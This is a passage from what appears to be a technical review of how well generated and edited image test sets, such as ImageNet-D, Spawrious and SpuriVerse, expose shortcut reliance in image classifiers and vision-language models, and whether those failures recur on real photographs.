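| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 46.4 | 64.9 | 54.5 |

Someone who chose SupER for its score on Spawrious would do 15 points worse on SpuCo Dogs than by simply giving rare groups extra weight. This gap doesn't seem to arise because the Spawrious images are generated. The top two methods are the same on Spawrious and Waterbirds-100%, but they differ between the two versions of Waterbirds, which are made from the same photographs. Across the nine methods with complete results, the rank correlation between those two versions is about 0.02, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

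Datasets differ in whether their training data includes exceptions to the link between class and background. The training sets of Waterbirds and SpuCo Dogs contain some examples of every group in the test, so a method can learn from the exceptions by giving them more weight. Spawrious and Waterbirds-100% test on groups that never appear in training. In the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, all the training groups are the same size, so giving rare groups more weight changes nothing, and the scores are identical to those of ordinary training.

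When the link between class and background has no exceptions, the data can't show which cue is the shortcut. Liu and colleagues give the example of waterbirds that always appear over water and landbirds that always appear over land. The same images and labels would work equally well for training a model to recognize backgrounds. SupER avoids this problem by taking the subject of the task, such as birds or dogs, as an input.

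Datasets without generated images also disagree with each other. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. They suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own data, and they measure similarity with a number, $K$:

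$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{model trained with rare groups weighted up})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{model trained ordinarily})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut makes the model much better on its worst group. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Bell and colleagues didn't test Spawrious, but $K$ should be close to zero on its many-to-many versions, because the two models would be trained in the same way. A practitioner could then wrongly conclude that the background hardly matters there.

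Shortcuts in ordinary data also tend to be weaker and messier than planted ones. In Spawrious, 92 to 100% of the training images follow the link, and the background is the only planted cue. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted links in medical data and found that special training methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the link was extreme. The choice of method may therefore matter less on real data. Bell and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a method on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, and got worst-group accuracies of 58.7%, 58.8% and 59.3%.

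## What do image-and-text models get wrong on generated images?

Lynch and colleagues could plant a shortcut in Spawrious because they chose every training image. CLIP-style models and large vision-language models learn from enormous collections of web images and text that nobody controls in this way, so researchers can only test the finished model and infer from its mistakes what it relies on. The way these models give their answers also affects their scores, sometimes as much as the images do.

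### CLIP on edited photographs

Li and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on ImageNet-E, a zero-shot version with no training on ImageNet labels and a version fine-tuned on those labels. The table compares both with a supervised ViT-B, a vision transformer of the same design trained on labeled photographs. All rows except the first show accuracy drops in percentage points.

| | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | Supervised ViT-B |
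|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original photographs | 80.0% | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Noise added and removed, no edit | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Simpler background | 11.6 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| More complex background | 15.3 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Background from another photograph | 20.1 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Object as large as possible | 3.3 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| Object at 5% of the image | 25.3 | 23.3 | 14.5 |
| Average of all ten edits | 19.06 | 18.30 | 11.05 |

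Zero-shot CLIP loses 8 points more than the ViT-B on average, but it also starts 15 points lower. This makes the two drops hard to compare, because a model with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose. As a share of correct answers, CLIP loses 24% and the ViT-B 12%, so the gap looks even wider. On the other hand, a model that is right 80% of the time probably gets more of its answers right by a narrow margin, and almost any disturbance can make those answers wrong.

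The fine-tuned version starts at 93.7%, nearly level with the ViT-B, and still loses 18.3 points. A low starting accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for CLIP's larger drop.

The editing process explains some of the gap between CLIP and the ViT-B. Adding noise to a photograph and removing it again, without any edit, lowers zero-shot CLIP's score by 4.9 points and the ViT-B's by less than one. If we subtract this loss from the drop on complex backgrounds, CLIP loses 10.4 points and the ViT-B 7.6, and the gap shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.8. For backgrounds from other photographs, the same subtraction shrinks the gap from 9.1 points to 5.1.

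Li and colleagues suggest that some of CLIP's capacity goes to unfamiliar kinds of images, at the expense of ordinary ones. Earlier work found zero-shot CLIP more robust than fine-tuned CLIP on unfamiliar images, but they found the opposite on ImageNet-E. They take this as a sign that their edited pictures stay close to ImageNet. However, the two versions differ by only 0.8 points on average, and although fine-tuning helped on most edits, it nearly tripled the loss on enlarged objects.

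### Does CLIP lose more than other models?

It depends on the test set.

| Test set | CLIP, reference accuracy | CLIP, drop | Supervised ViT-B, reference accuracy | Supervised ViT-B, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-E | 80.0% | 19.1 | 95.4% | 11.1 |
| LANCE | 56.3% | 8.0 | 85.4% | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-D | 68.0% | 46.1 | 72.1% | 60.1 |

On LANCE, CLIP has the largest drop of the four models, but its standard error is about 2.7 points by the same rough method as for the ResNet-50, so the 1.6-point gap to the ViT-B means little. The gap also reverses if we count an answer as correct whenever the true class is among the model's five best guesses. CLIP then loses 2.6 points, the least of the four, and the ViT-B loses 3.5. When CLIP's first guess becomes wrong, its second or third guess often seems to be the true class.

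Prabhu and colleagues also used CLIP to choose LANCE's images, keeping an edited photograph only if CLIP placed it closer to the edited caption than to the original one. It's hard to tell whether this helps or hurts CLIP, because the edit is probably clearer in the images they kept, but those are also the images in which it moves CLIP's embedding the furthest.

On ImageNet-D the order is reversed, and CLIP loses 14 points less than a vision transformer of the same size. The surrogates bias this set against both CLIP models and classifiers trained on ImageNet, but the generator may give CLIP an advantage. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with the text encoder of a CLIP-style model, so its images of a backpack may match CLIP's embedding of "backpack" unusually well. CLIP ViT-L/14 is more accurate on the unselected pool than on photographs, which fits this explanation.

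Zhang and colleagues don't measure any of these effects, so we can't tell from ImageNet-D whether CLIP copes better with odd backgrounds and materials. Still, one pattern in the table seems plausible. ImageNet-E and LANCE use edited ImageNet photographs, which suits models trained on ImageNet labels. ImageNet-D's pictures come entirely from a generator, and CLIP's broader training may help more there.

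### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP-style models can also search for the caption that best fits a picture, or the picture that best fits a caption. Le and colleagues tested this with COCO-Counterfactuals, which contains pairs of generated images whose captions differ by one noun. In one pair, for example, a child holds a remote control in the first image and a toy in the second. Because the correct caption changes with the picture, the test measures whether a model notices the swap, not whether it ignores an irrelevant attribute.

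The main comparison covers BridgeTower and Flava, which, like CLIP, score how well an image and a text match. It leaves out CLIP because CLIP had been used to filter the images. BridgeTower ranked the correct caption first for 21.7% of the generated images, a relative loss of 51% compared with the original photographs and captions. Flava's relative loss was 57%. When the test included only the images that human annotators had matched to the right caption, the losses fell to 41% for BridgeTower and 47% for Flava.

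When Flava searched for pictures by caption instead, removing the doubtful images cut its loss from 16% to 3%. That may be partly because a smaller collection is easier to search. The comparison with photographs is also flawed when models search for captions. MS-COCO, the source of the captions, has about five per photograph, so a model often has several correct answers to find, but only one for each generated picture.

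### Two options and a tempting wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues test large vision-language models with the two-option question described earlier. The wrong option is the incorrect label that CLIP ViT-L/14 scores highest, such as "measuring cup" for a freckled spatula or "mixing bowl" for a painted ladle.

The table shows percent accuracy on the same test with ImageNet photographs and with each of the three parts of ImageNet-D. The last column covers all 4,835 pictures.

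| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 |

These scores look far better than the 22% of CLIP ViT-B/16, but a model that picks at random gets 50%. Suppose a model recognizes the object in a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest. Then

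$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad k = 2\cdot\text{score} - 1$$

After correcting for guessing, MiniGPT-4's score of 72% would mean that it recognized the object in 44% of the pictures, compared with 78% on ImageNet. Its drop would then be 34 points instead of 17.

The formula doesn't work for LLaVA on materials, because a score of 36.28% would give a negative $k$, which is impossible. Random guessing on 573 pictures would nearly always produce a score between 46% and 54%, so LLaVA picks the wrong label more often than it would by guessing.

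CLIP ViT-L/14 is one of the surrogates, so it misclassified every picture in the set. As the wrong label for each picture, Zhang and colleagues chose the model's strongest wrong label, which is the answer it actually gave. CLIP ViT-L/14 would therefore score 0% on this test, and a vision-language model's error rate is the share of pictures on which it repeats CLIP's mistake. That share is 64% on materials for LLaVA and about 33% for LLaVA-1.5.

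LLaVA also takes its image features from CLIP ViT-L/14, so it is not surprising that the two make the same mistakes. But LLaVA-1.5 uses the larger-image version of that encoder, which is also a surrogate, and scores 31 points higher on materials. The encoder's output must contain enough information to identify many of these objects, even though CLIP misclassifies them when it compares that output with the class descriptions.

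LLaVA and both versions of LLaVA-NeXT do much worse on textures and materials than on backgrounds, LLaVA-1.5 does somewhat worse, and MiniGPT-4 scores the same on all three. An unusual background doesn't change the object's surface, so a model can still use the surface to recognize the object. With a leather backpack or a painted ladle, the surface suggests something else. That is a reasonable explanation for LLaVA's scores, but the selection could produce the same pattern if the surrogates' mistakes on materials were more tempting than their mistakes on backgrounds. Most ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, do a little worse on backgrounds.

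A newer model doesn't always score higher. Zhang and colleagues note that LLaVA-NeXT beats LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, but scores lower on ImageNet-D. This is true of the 34B version, but the 13B version in their supplement scores about a point higher than LLaVA-1.5. The two LLaVA-NeXT versions have different language models and differ by 18 points on textures, so the language model matters a great deal even in a task that seems purely visual.

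As with CLIP, much of the drop in accuracy comes from selecting images that fooled the surrogate models. On ImageNet photographs that fooled the same surrogates, LLaVA scored 41.43% and MiniGPT-4 65.22%. Both scores are lower than on ImageNet-D, even though nobody had changed any attributes in the photographs.

### What would an open question test?

An open question, such as "What is the main object in this image?", tests whether the model can name the object without being given options. The two-option test makes this easier by supplying the right word. It can also mislead a model that would have said "ladle" on its own, because the model may be swayed by a wrong option such as "mixing bowl".

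Open answers would also show what kind of mistake the model made. For a bench in a swimming pool, "a pool" would mean that the model described the setting, and "a diving board" that it misread the object. With two options, both mistakes look the same. But open answers are hard to score, and requiring a strict match with the category names would mark good answers wrong.

A compromise is to list all 113 categories, which brings chance accuracy below 1% and still lets a program score the answers. Shuffling the options would also help. Zhang and colleagues print a prompt that lists the true category first, and they don't mention shuffling, so a model that tends to pick the first option would get a higher score.

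Adding an option such as "neither" or "can't tell" may not help much. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of whether vision-language benchmarks test vision, gave seven models an explicit "unknown" option. With no image, six never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it for 11% of questions. With heavy noise over the image, Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B chose it about 80% of the time, but LLaVA-7B and Qwen3-8B still never did.

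### SpuriVerse: cues that mislead newer models

The image-and-text models that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2021 to 2024. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 vision-language models, including GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They looked for shortcuts that these models already have, in five steps:

1. Give GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks, and collect the 11,225 it gets wrong.
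2. Ask GPT-4o which errors come from a misleading cue, and have people check its answers. GPT-4o proposed 1,717 and people accepted 194.
3. For each of the 194, have GPT-4o write two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. Generate ten images from each description with Stable Diffusion, and have people check them.
5. Keep the question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max does at least 30 points worse on the images with the cue.

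This left 124 questions. In one, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. In others, someone walking with ski poles seems to be skiing, or a scarf looks like a stuffed toy. About a third of the cues are accompanying objects, and others are backgrounds, textures or materials. In the largest group, 37%, something more eye-catching draws attention away from the subject, which is a different kind of problem.

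| Model | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.6% | 64.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The gaps of 30 to 50 points don't measure the effect of the cue, because the two columns use different questions. The ordinary questions are a random sample, while the others started out as ones GPT-4o got wrong. The images without the cue would be a better reference, but they were also used in the selection. A model that gets half the answers right with or without the cue will, by chance, score at least 30 points lower on ten images with the cue than on ten without it about 13% of the time. With three such models, at least one would do so on about a third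 of the questions. Some of the 124 cues may therefore be harmless, and testing each question on a fresh batch of images would show which.

Still, o3 and o4-mini had no part in the last step and barely beat guessing, so these cues do seem to mislead models from early 2025. They may not do so very often, since the 194 confirmed cases are 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.35% of all the questions. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-4o had to diagnose its own mistakes first and could have missed many.

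Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the model about misleading cues and told it to describe them before answering. GPT-4o rose from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated images, and Llama-3.2-11B from 29.8% to 52.5%. But Llama-3.2-11B had scored 42.6% on the same images in the main experiment, without the warning. Because two runs of the same model differed by 13 points, the ranking in the table is only approximate.

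Further training on the generated images had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on original benchmark questions with cues it hadn't met in training. Yang and colleagues think it learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. However, its accuracy fell by 14 points on questions without misleading cues. A model could get both results by learning that the obvious answer is usually wrong, because it always is in this training set.

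### When the familiar answer wins

A second line of work alters the object itself and tests whether models detect the change. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on counting questions about pictures such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, average accuracy over seven kinds of task was 17.05%, and 76% of the answers matched the normal version of the object.

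The animals were hardest. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew 100 animals from the side, then added a leg to each. People kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear, and the five models counted the legs correctly in 2% of cases. On yes-or-no questions about whether an altered picture showed the normal version ("Is this an animal with 4 legs?"), the models were right about 25% of the time across the tasks, when guessing would give 50%. As with LLaVA on materials, a score below chance shows that something biases the model toward the wrong answer.

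Here the attraction seems to come from the models' language part. A simple classifier on top of their image encoders could count the legs with 95% accuracy, so the encoders' output contained information about the extra leg.

One experiment in the paper does change an attribute, the background. Removing it raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, and Vo and colleagues conclude that the background encourages the model to give the familiar answer. That average covers all seven tasks, but only the animals and logos look like photographs. The rest are drawings such as flags, chessboards and optical illusions, where "background" sometimes means the rest of the pattern. Removing the background may also help because it leaves less to look at.

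*CounterCount* (2026) also uses counting tests of this kind. It criticizes CDH-Bench, a similar set from the same year, for including ambiguous images. Ambiguity matters more in these tests than in ImageNet-D, because the correct answer depends on a small detail that the generator may have drawn badly.

*Seeing without Looking* tests reliance on accompanying objects and settings more directly. In pictures made by Gemini 3, it replaces an object with another and measures how often a model still answers "yes" when asked about the original, which a model that relied on the object itself would never do.

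| Model | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% |

The newer models do better than LLaVA-1.5, but within the Qwen family the smallest model makes the fewest mistakes. Some models may be more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so a fair comparison also needs the rate of "yes" answers for objects unrelated to the scene.

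Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 did about as badly at counting as the models they tested first. Those two and Qwen3-VL, all released in 2025, are the newest models in these experiments. None of the experiments tests whether models can identify an object when only its background, texture or material changes, as ImageNet-D does.

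## Do failures found on generated images recur on real photographs?

A classifier may mistake a generated fly for a bee when the fly sits on a flower. To learn whether it makes the same mistake with real flies, researchers have to test it on photographs of flies on flowers. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model could score the same on generated images and photographs while failing on different classes and backgrounds in each.

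A failure found on generated images may not recur on real photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a network trained on correctly labeled generated images and on photographs with inverted labels. The network had low error on generated images and high error on real ones, which is possible because a network can easily tell the two apart. The researchers built it as an extreme case, and otherwise found that errors on generated and real images were "somewhat predictive" of one another. Even then, a single failure could easily occur only on generated images.

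### What a confirmation needs

Checking the fly failure on real photographs takes two sets, one of flies on flowers and one of flies elsewhere. Without the second set, we couldn't tell whether a classifier that mistakes 7% of flies on flowers for bees does so just as often with other flies. The sets should match in the size of the fly, the camera angle and the source of the photographs. People should check the labels. Choosing photographs by how the model classifies them would reintroduce the selection effects seen in ImageNet-D.

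Both sets also have to be large enough. Suppose a classifier names 90% of the reference photographs correctly and we suspect that the attribute lowers this to 80%. The number of photographs needed in each set is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times 0.1+0.8\times 0.2)}{(0.9-0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The second bracket adds the variances of a single right-or-wrong result in each set.

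Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 200 photographs with the attribute and 200 without. Detecting a fall to 60% takes only about 30 in each set, and a fall to 85% takes about 680. With 30 photographs per set, a test would detect the fall to 80% about one time in five.

Photographing the same objects in both settings reduces the number of photographs needed. If the model gets 12% of objects right only in the first setting and 2% right only in the second, about 110 objects are enough to detect the difference. Even 400 separate photographs of household objects would cost a little under $200 at ObjectNet's pay and rejection rate.

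Real photographs of crayfish in nets are harder to find. Researchers use generators partly because such photographs are scarce, but the scarcer they are, the harder it is to confirm that a failure found on generated images also occurs on real ones.

### Flies on flowers, crayfish in nets

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, generated many pictures of a class with Imagen, a text-to-image model, and classified them with a ResNet-50. They used a captioning model to describe the pictures that the ResNet-50 got wrong, then used these descriptions as new prompts. If a description such as "it is on a flower" produced many more mistakes than the plain prompt, the detail it added was a possible cause.

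On generated pictures, the ResNet-50 mistook flies for bees 0.0014% of the time with the plain prompt and 0.72% of the time when the prompt added a flower. It mistook crayfish for chainlink fences 0.00047% of the time with the plain prompt and 1.73% of the time when the crayfish was in a net. A third failure, labeling Persian cats in front of green backgrounds as snow leopards, occurred about once in 31,000 pictures. Wiles and colleagues did not test this failure on photographs, and it is too rare to check that way.

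They checked the other two on photographs from Google Image Search, 30 each for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". The number of flies labeled as bees rose from zero for "fly" to two for "fly on flower", and the number of crayfish labeled as chainlink fences rose from zero for "crayfish" to four for "crayfish in net". They conclude that the failures extend to real photographs.

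The evidence is thin. If flowers made no difference and the classifier labeled two of the 60 flies as bees, both would be among the 30 on flowers about a quarter of the time. If nets made no difference, all four misclassified crayfish would be in the net set about 6% of the time. The type of fly may also be a confounder, since many flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which look like bees, while a search for "fly" probably returns more houseflies.

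If both failures are real, they are more common on photographs than on generated images, at about 7% against 0.7% for the flies and 13% against 1.7% for the crayfish. Wiles and colleagues similarly found that the same classifier failed on 8% of ImageNet's fly photographs, compared with 0.48% of generated flies. They suggest that the generator draws more typical examples of each class.

An appendix covers 36 more failures, tested with five ResNet-50s on the first 100 Google results for each description. Only six of the 36 mistakes occurred on the photographs. In all six, the attribute made the mistake more common, which would happen by chance about once in 64 tries. The table compares four of these six with two that did not recur. Its percentages are the share of images given the listed wrong label, first without the attribute and then with it.

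| Failure | Wrong label | Generated pictures | Google photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin in flight | Hummingbird | 0.003% → 7.4% | 1.1% → 10.3% |
| Orange and white chameleon holding a stick | Agama (a lizard) | 0.15% → 1.0% | 1.7% → 4.4% |
| Lighthouse on a small island | Submarine | 0.04% → 12.5% | 0.4% → 2.7% |
| Lighter with a flame | Candle | 5.4% → 41.7% | 0.7% → 2.6% |
| White, fluffy feather boa | Maltese dog | 4.6% → 41.7% | 0% → 0% |
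| White envelope with a red dot | Ping-pong ball | 1.0% → 75% | 0% → 0% |

The robin increase is the best confirmed of these, from roughly one photograph in 100 to ten. The other three increases are two or three photographs each.

Wiles and colleagues think the remaining 30 failures didn't show up because there were too few photographs. That is plausible for the rare failures, but six of the 30 had occurred on at least 12.5% of the generated pictures, and at that rate 100 photographs would almost certainly include at least one failure. For those six, either the search results didn't show the requested attribute, which Wiles and colleagues say can happen with later results, or the generated pictures misled the classifier in a way that photographs don't. For example, a generated envelope with a large red dot may not look much like an envelope.

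### An orange minivan in the snow

Some failures may occur only when several attributes are combined. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) tested five ImageNet classifiers on generated images of minivans that varied in viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. They covered 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, with 16 images each.

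One of the worst descriptions was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, which classifiers often labeled "snowplow". Changing one attribute at a time didn't mislead a vision transformer, but the full combination did in 300 of 1,000 pictures. Metzen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because snowplows are often orange and stand in snow, and their plows aren't visible from behind.

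This is the only failure they checked on photographs. They took the 16 images in LAION-5B that best matched the description, using CLIP to search and people to remove bad matches.

| Classifier | Generated pictures labeled "snowplow" | Photographs labeled "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

The failure recurred on real photographs, and for ConvNeXt-B it was far worse there than on generated images, where its failure rate was 1%. Metzen and colleagues reasonably cite that 1% as a sign that the generated minivans look like minivans, but anyone who had chosen ConvNeXt-B because of it would have been badly misled.

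The paper reports no photographs of minivans in other settings, so we don't know how much of the error comes from the colour, snow and viewpoint together. Some real orange vans in snowy forests may also be road-maintenance vehicles, which look more like snowplows than a family minivan does.

The same search found a more serious possible failure. On generated portraits of old African men with long hair, a classifier scored "ape" above its label for humans up to a quarter of the time. Metzen and colleagues compared only these two of the classifier's scores, and they note that the portraits look much alike. They didn't test whether the failure recurs on photographs of people, although it would do the most harm if it did.

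Vendrow and colleagues did a similar small check, photographing one real plate with and without food. So the published checks of individual failures cover very few photographs, and most have no closely matched reference set.

### Searching photographs from the start

Failures can also be found on real photographs without generating images. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that searches LAION-5B with CLIP. A user types a description, such as "stop sign", and marks the model's mistakes on the retrieved photographs. The tool then looks for photographs similar to the mistakes, while a language model suggests new descriptions. Users found, for example, that ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, associates kitchen countertops with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons.

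Gao and colleagues then tested 30 of the descriptions on 50 new photographs each, leaving out any that users had seen during the search. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of these photographs, compared with 1.3% for plain searches such as "a photo of a banana". This is a much better check than 16 or 30 photographs, and using different photographs to find and confirm failures removes most of the selection effect. The plain searches are only a rough reference because they don't match the size or pose of the object.

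They also tested Domino, a method that groups a model's mistakes on ImageNet photographs and writes a caption for each group. On new photographs matching the captions, ViT-H/14 got 7 to 9% wrong, a lower error rate than on ImageNet. For example, one caption described a woman on a chair holding a broom, and the model got only 10% of new photographs matching it wrong. The original mistakes were already on real photographs, so the captions had probably missed their cause. A failure found on generated images can likewise fail to recur on real photographs because its description is wrong.

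AdaVision can only find what is in LAION, and CLIP's search gets worse as descriptions become more complex. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, combine the two approaches by using generated images as search queries. They look for photographs in which a vision-language model answers "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard. For each object, they

1. adjust the input to a diffusion model until it draws a picture that makes the vision-language model say "yes" while a separate object detector finds no such object,
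2. use CLIP to retrieve real photographs that resemble the picture,
3. keep the photographs that cause the same error and search for more like them.

The first step minimizes

$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{yes}) - \log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object})\big)$$

where the second term stops the diffusion model from simply drawing the object.

With text queries alone, the search found 99,300 photographs that misled PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, across 380 objects. With generated images as queries it found 221,700. For two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, generated images raised the number by 55% and 70%. Some of the errors were hard to guess in advance, such as photographs of beads in which PaliGemma saw a leopard. (Augustin and colleagues point out that there are "leopard beads" with a leopard pattern, although the beads in these photographs were a different kind.)

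DASH is the strongest evidence here that errors on generated images can recur on real photographs. But it keeps only photographs that mislead the model, so its counts don't measure what share of the generated errors recur or how often a user would meet them. DASH will also find many such photographs for a model that tends to answer "yes".

CounterAnimal tests CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, a general weakness also found with generated test sets. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site for nature observations, grouped by whether the background is common or uncommon. CLIP models do well on the common backgrounds and much worse on the uncommon ones. The photographs are unedited, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes, so a generator can't have caused this drop.

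Some of the gap between CounterAnimal's easy and hard images may come from how they were selected. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes the dataset as split by CLIP's own accuracy, which would build part of the gap into the data. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the gap. An animal in an unusual place may also be smaller, further away or better hidden.

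### Does better training count as evidence?

Some researchers train a model on generated or edited images, show that it improves on photographs, and take this as indirect evidence that those images captured a real weakness.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on easy ImageNet-D pictures, and its accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs rose from 21.51% to 26.12%. But extra ImageNet photographs alone gave about 70% of that gain.

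Li and colleagues found on ImageNet-E that changing the background lowers classifiers' accuracy, and then trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with swapped backgrounds. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 6.5% to 9.4% on ImageNet-A. The gain on ImageNet-A is consistent with the ImageNet-E finding, since many ImageNet-A photographs have unusual or cluttered backgrounds. But swapping backgrounds also makes the training pictures more varied, which often improves accuracy whatever the original weakness was.

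Gao and colleagues ran a more informative repair experiment, using only photographs. They fine-tuned one copy of ViT-H/14 on 600 photographs of the failures users had found and, for comparison, another copy on 600 ordinary photographs from LAION. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test photographs | Before | After ordinary photographs | After photographs of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of the failures, from LAION | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
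| New examples of the failures, from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Similar scenes with a different correct answer | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

Training on the failures helped most, and it worked on photographs from a source that the search hadn't used. The third row is a check that the model didn't learn a new shortcut, such as answering "banana" for every kitchen countertop. Training on ordinary photographs produced about half of the improvement on the failures. Without that comparison, all of the improvement would seem to come from training on the failures.

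Training on generated images can also fail to help even when testing on them is sound, because a test image needs the right label and a single intended change, while a training image only has to improve the model. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) trained a CLIP model further on 139,000 Stable Diffusion pictures of aircraft, which raised its accuracy on real aircraft from 64.9% to 68.7%. The same number of photographs from LAION raised it to 82.7%. On some other tasks, generated pictures lowered accuracy. They attribute the weaker results from generated pictures partly to blur and other artifacts, and partly to wrong details in the objects. Those flaws would also damage a test of aircraft types, but they might matter little in a test of whether a classifier can recognize a bench in a swimming pool.

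Repair experiments would be better evidence if they targeted one failure at a time. For example, researchers could train one copy of a classifier on generated images of flies on flowers and another on the same number of generated images of flies elsewhere, then test both on real photographs of flies on flowers. If the first copy did better, it would have learned something from the generated flowers that holds for real ones. But anyone with those photographs could test the original classifier on them directly, and on photographs of flies elsewhere, to see whether it makes the mistake.

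## Do scores on generated sets predict scores on real photographs?

Someone choosing a model for a car that has to drive in snow wants a generated test to predict how much accuracy each model will lose in real snow and which model will do best there. A test can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose three models with the same starting accuracy lose 10, 20 and 30 points on generated snow but 5, 10 and 15 on real snow. The generated test doubles every drop but ranks the models correctly. If they instead lose 10, 11 and 12 points on generated snow and 12, 11 and 10 on real snow, the test gets the sizes about right but reverses the order.

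### What blur and noise predicted

Researchers faced this question before they had good image generators. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to learn whether robustness to artificial changes, such as ImageNet-C's corruptions, carries over to unmodified photographs from new sources. These sources included ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet.

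More accurate models tend to do better on every set, which makes robustness hard to isolate. Taori and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs against its accuracy on the new photographs. They plotted $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ instead of the accuracy $a$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point is harder to gain. For 78 models trained in the standard way, the points lay close to a line, a pattern that later papers call accuracy on the line. The line explained nearly all of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet ($r^2$ = 0.95).

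Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary photographs, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new ones, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line predicts. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 66% for A and 78% for B, then A has an effective robustness of +9 points and B of −2, although B is still one point more accurate on the new photographs.

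A training method can also raise effective robustness while lowering the model's accuracy. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on average, but the ResNet-50s among them scored 8.5 points lower on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 trained without it.

Taori and colleagues tested whether models with high effective robustness on artificial changes also had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. No single artificial change consistently predicted the results on new photographs. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training a model on them didn't give it much effective robustness.

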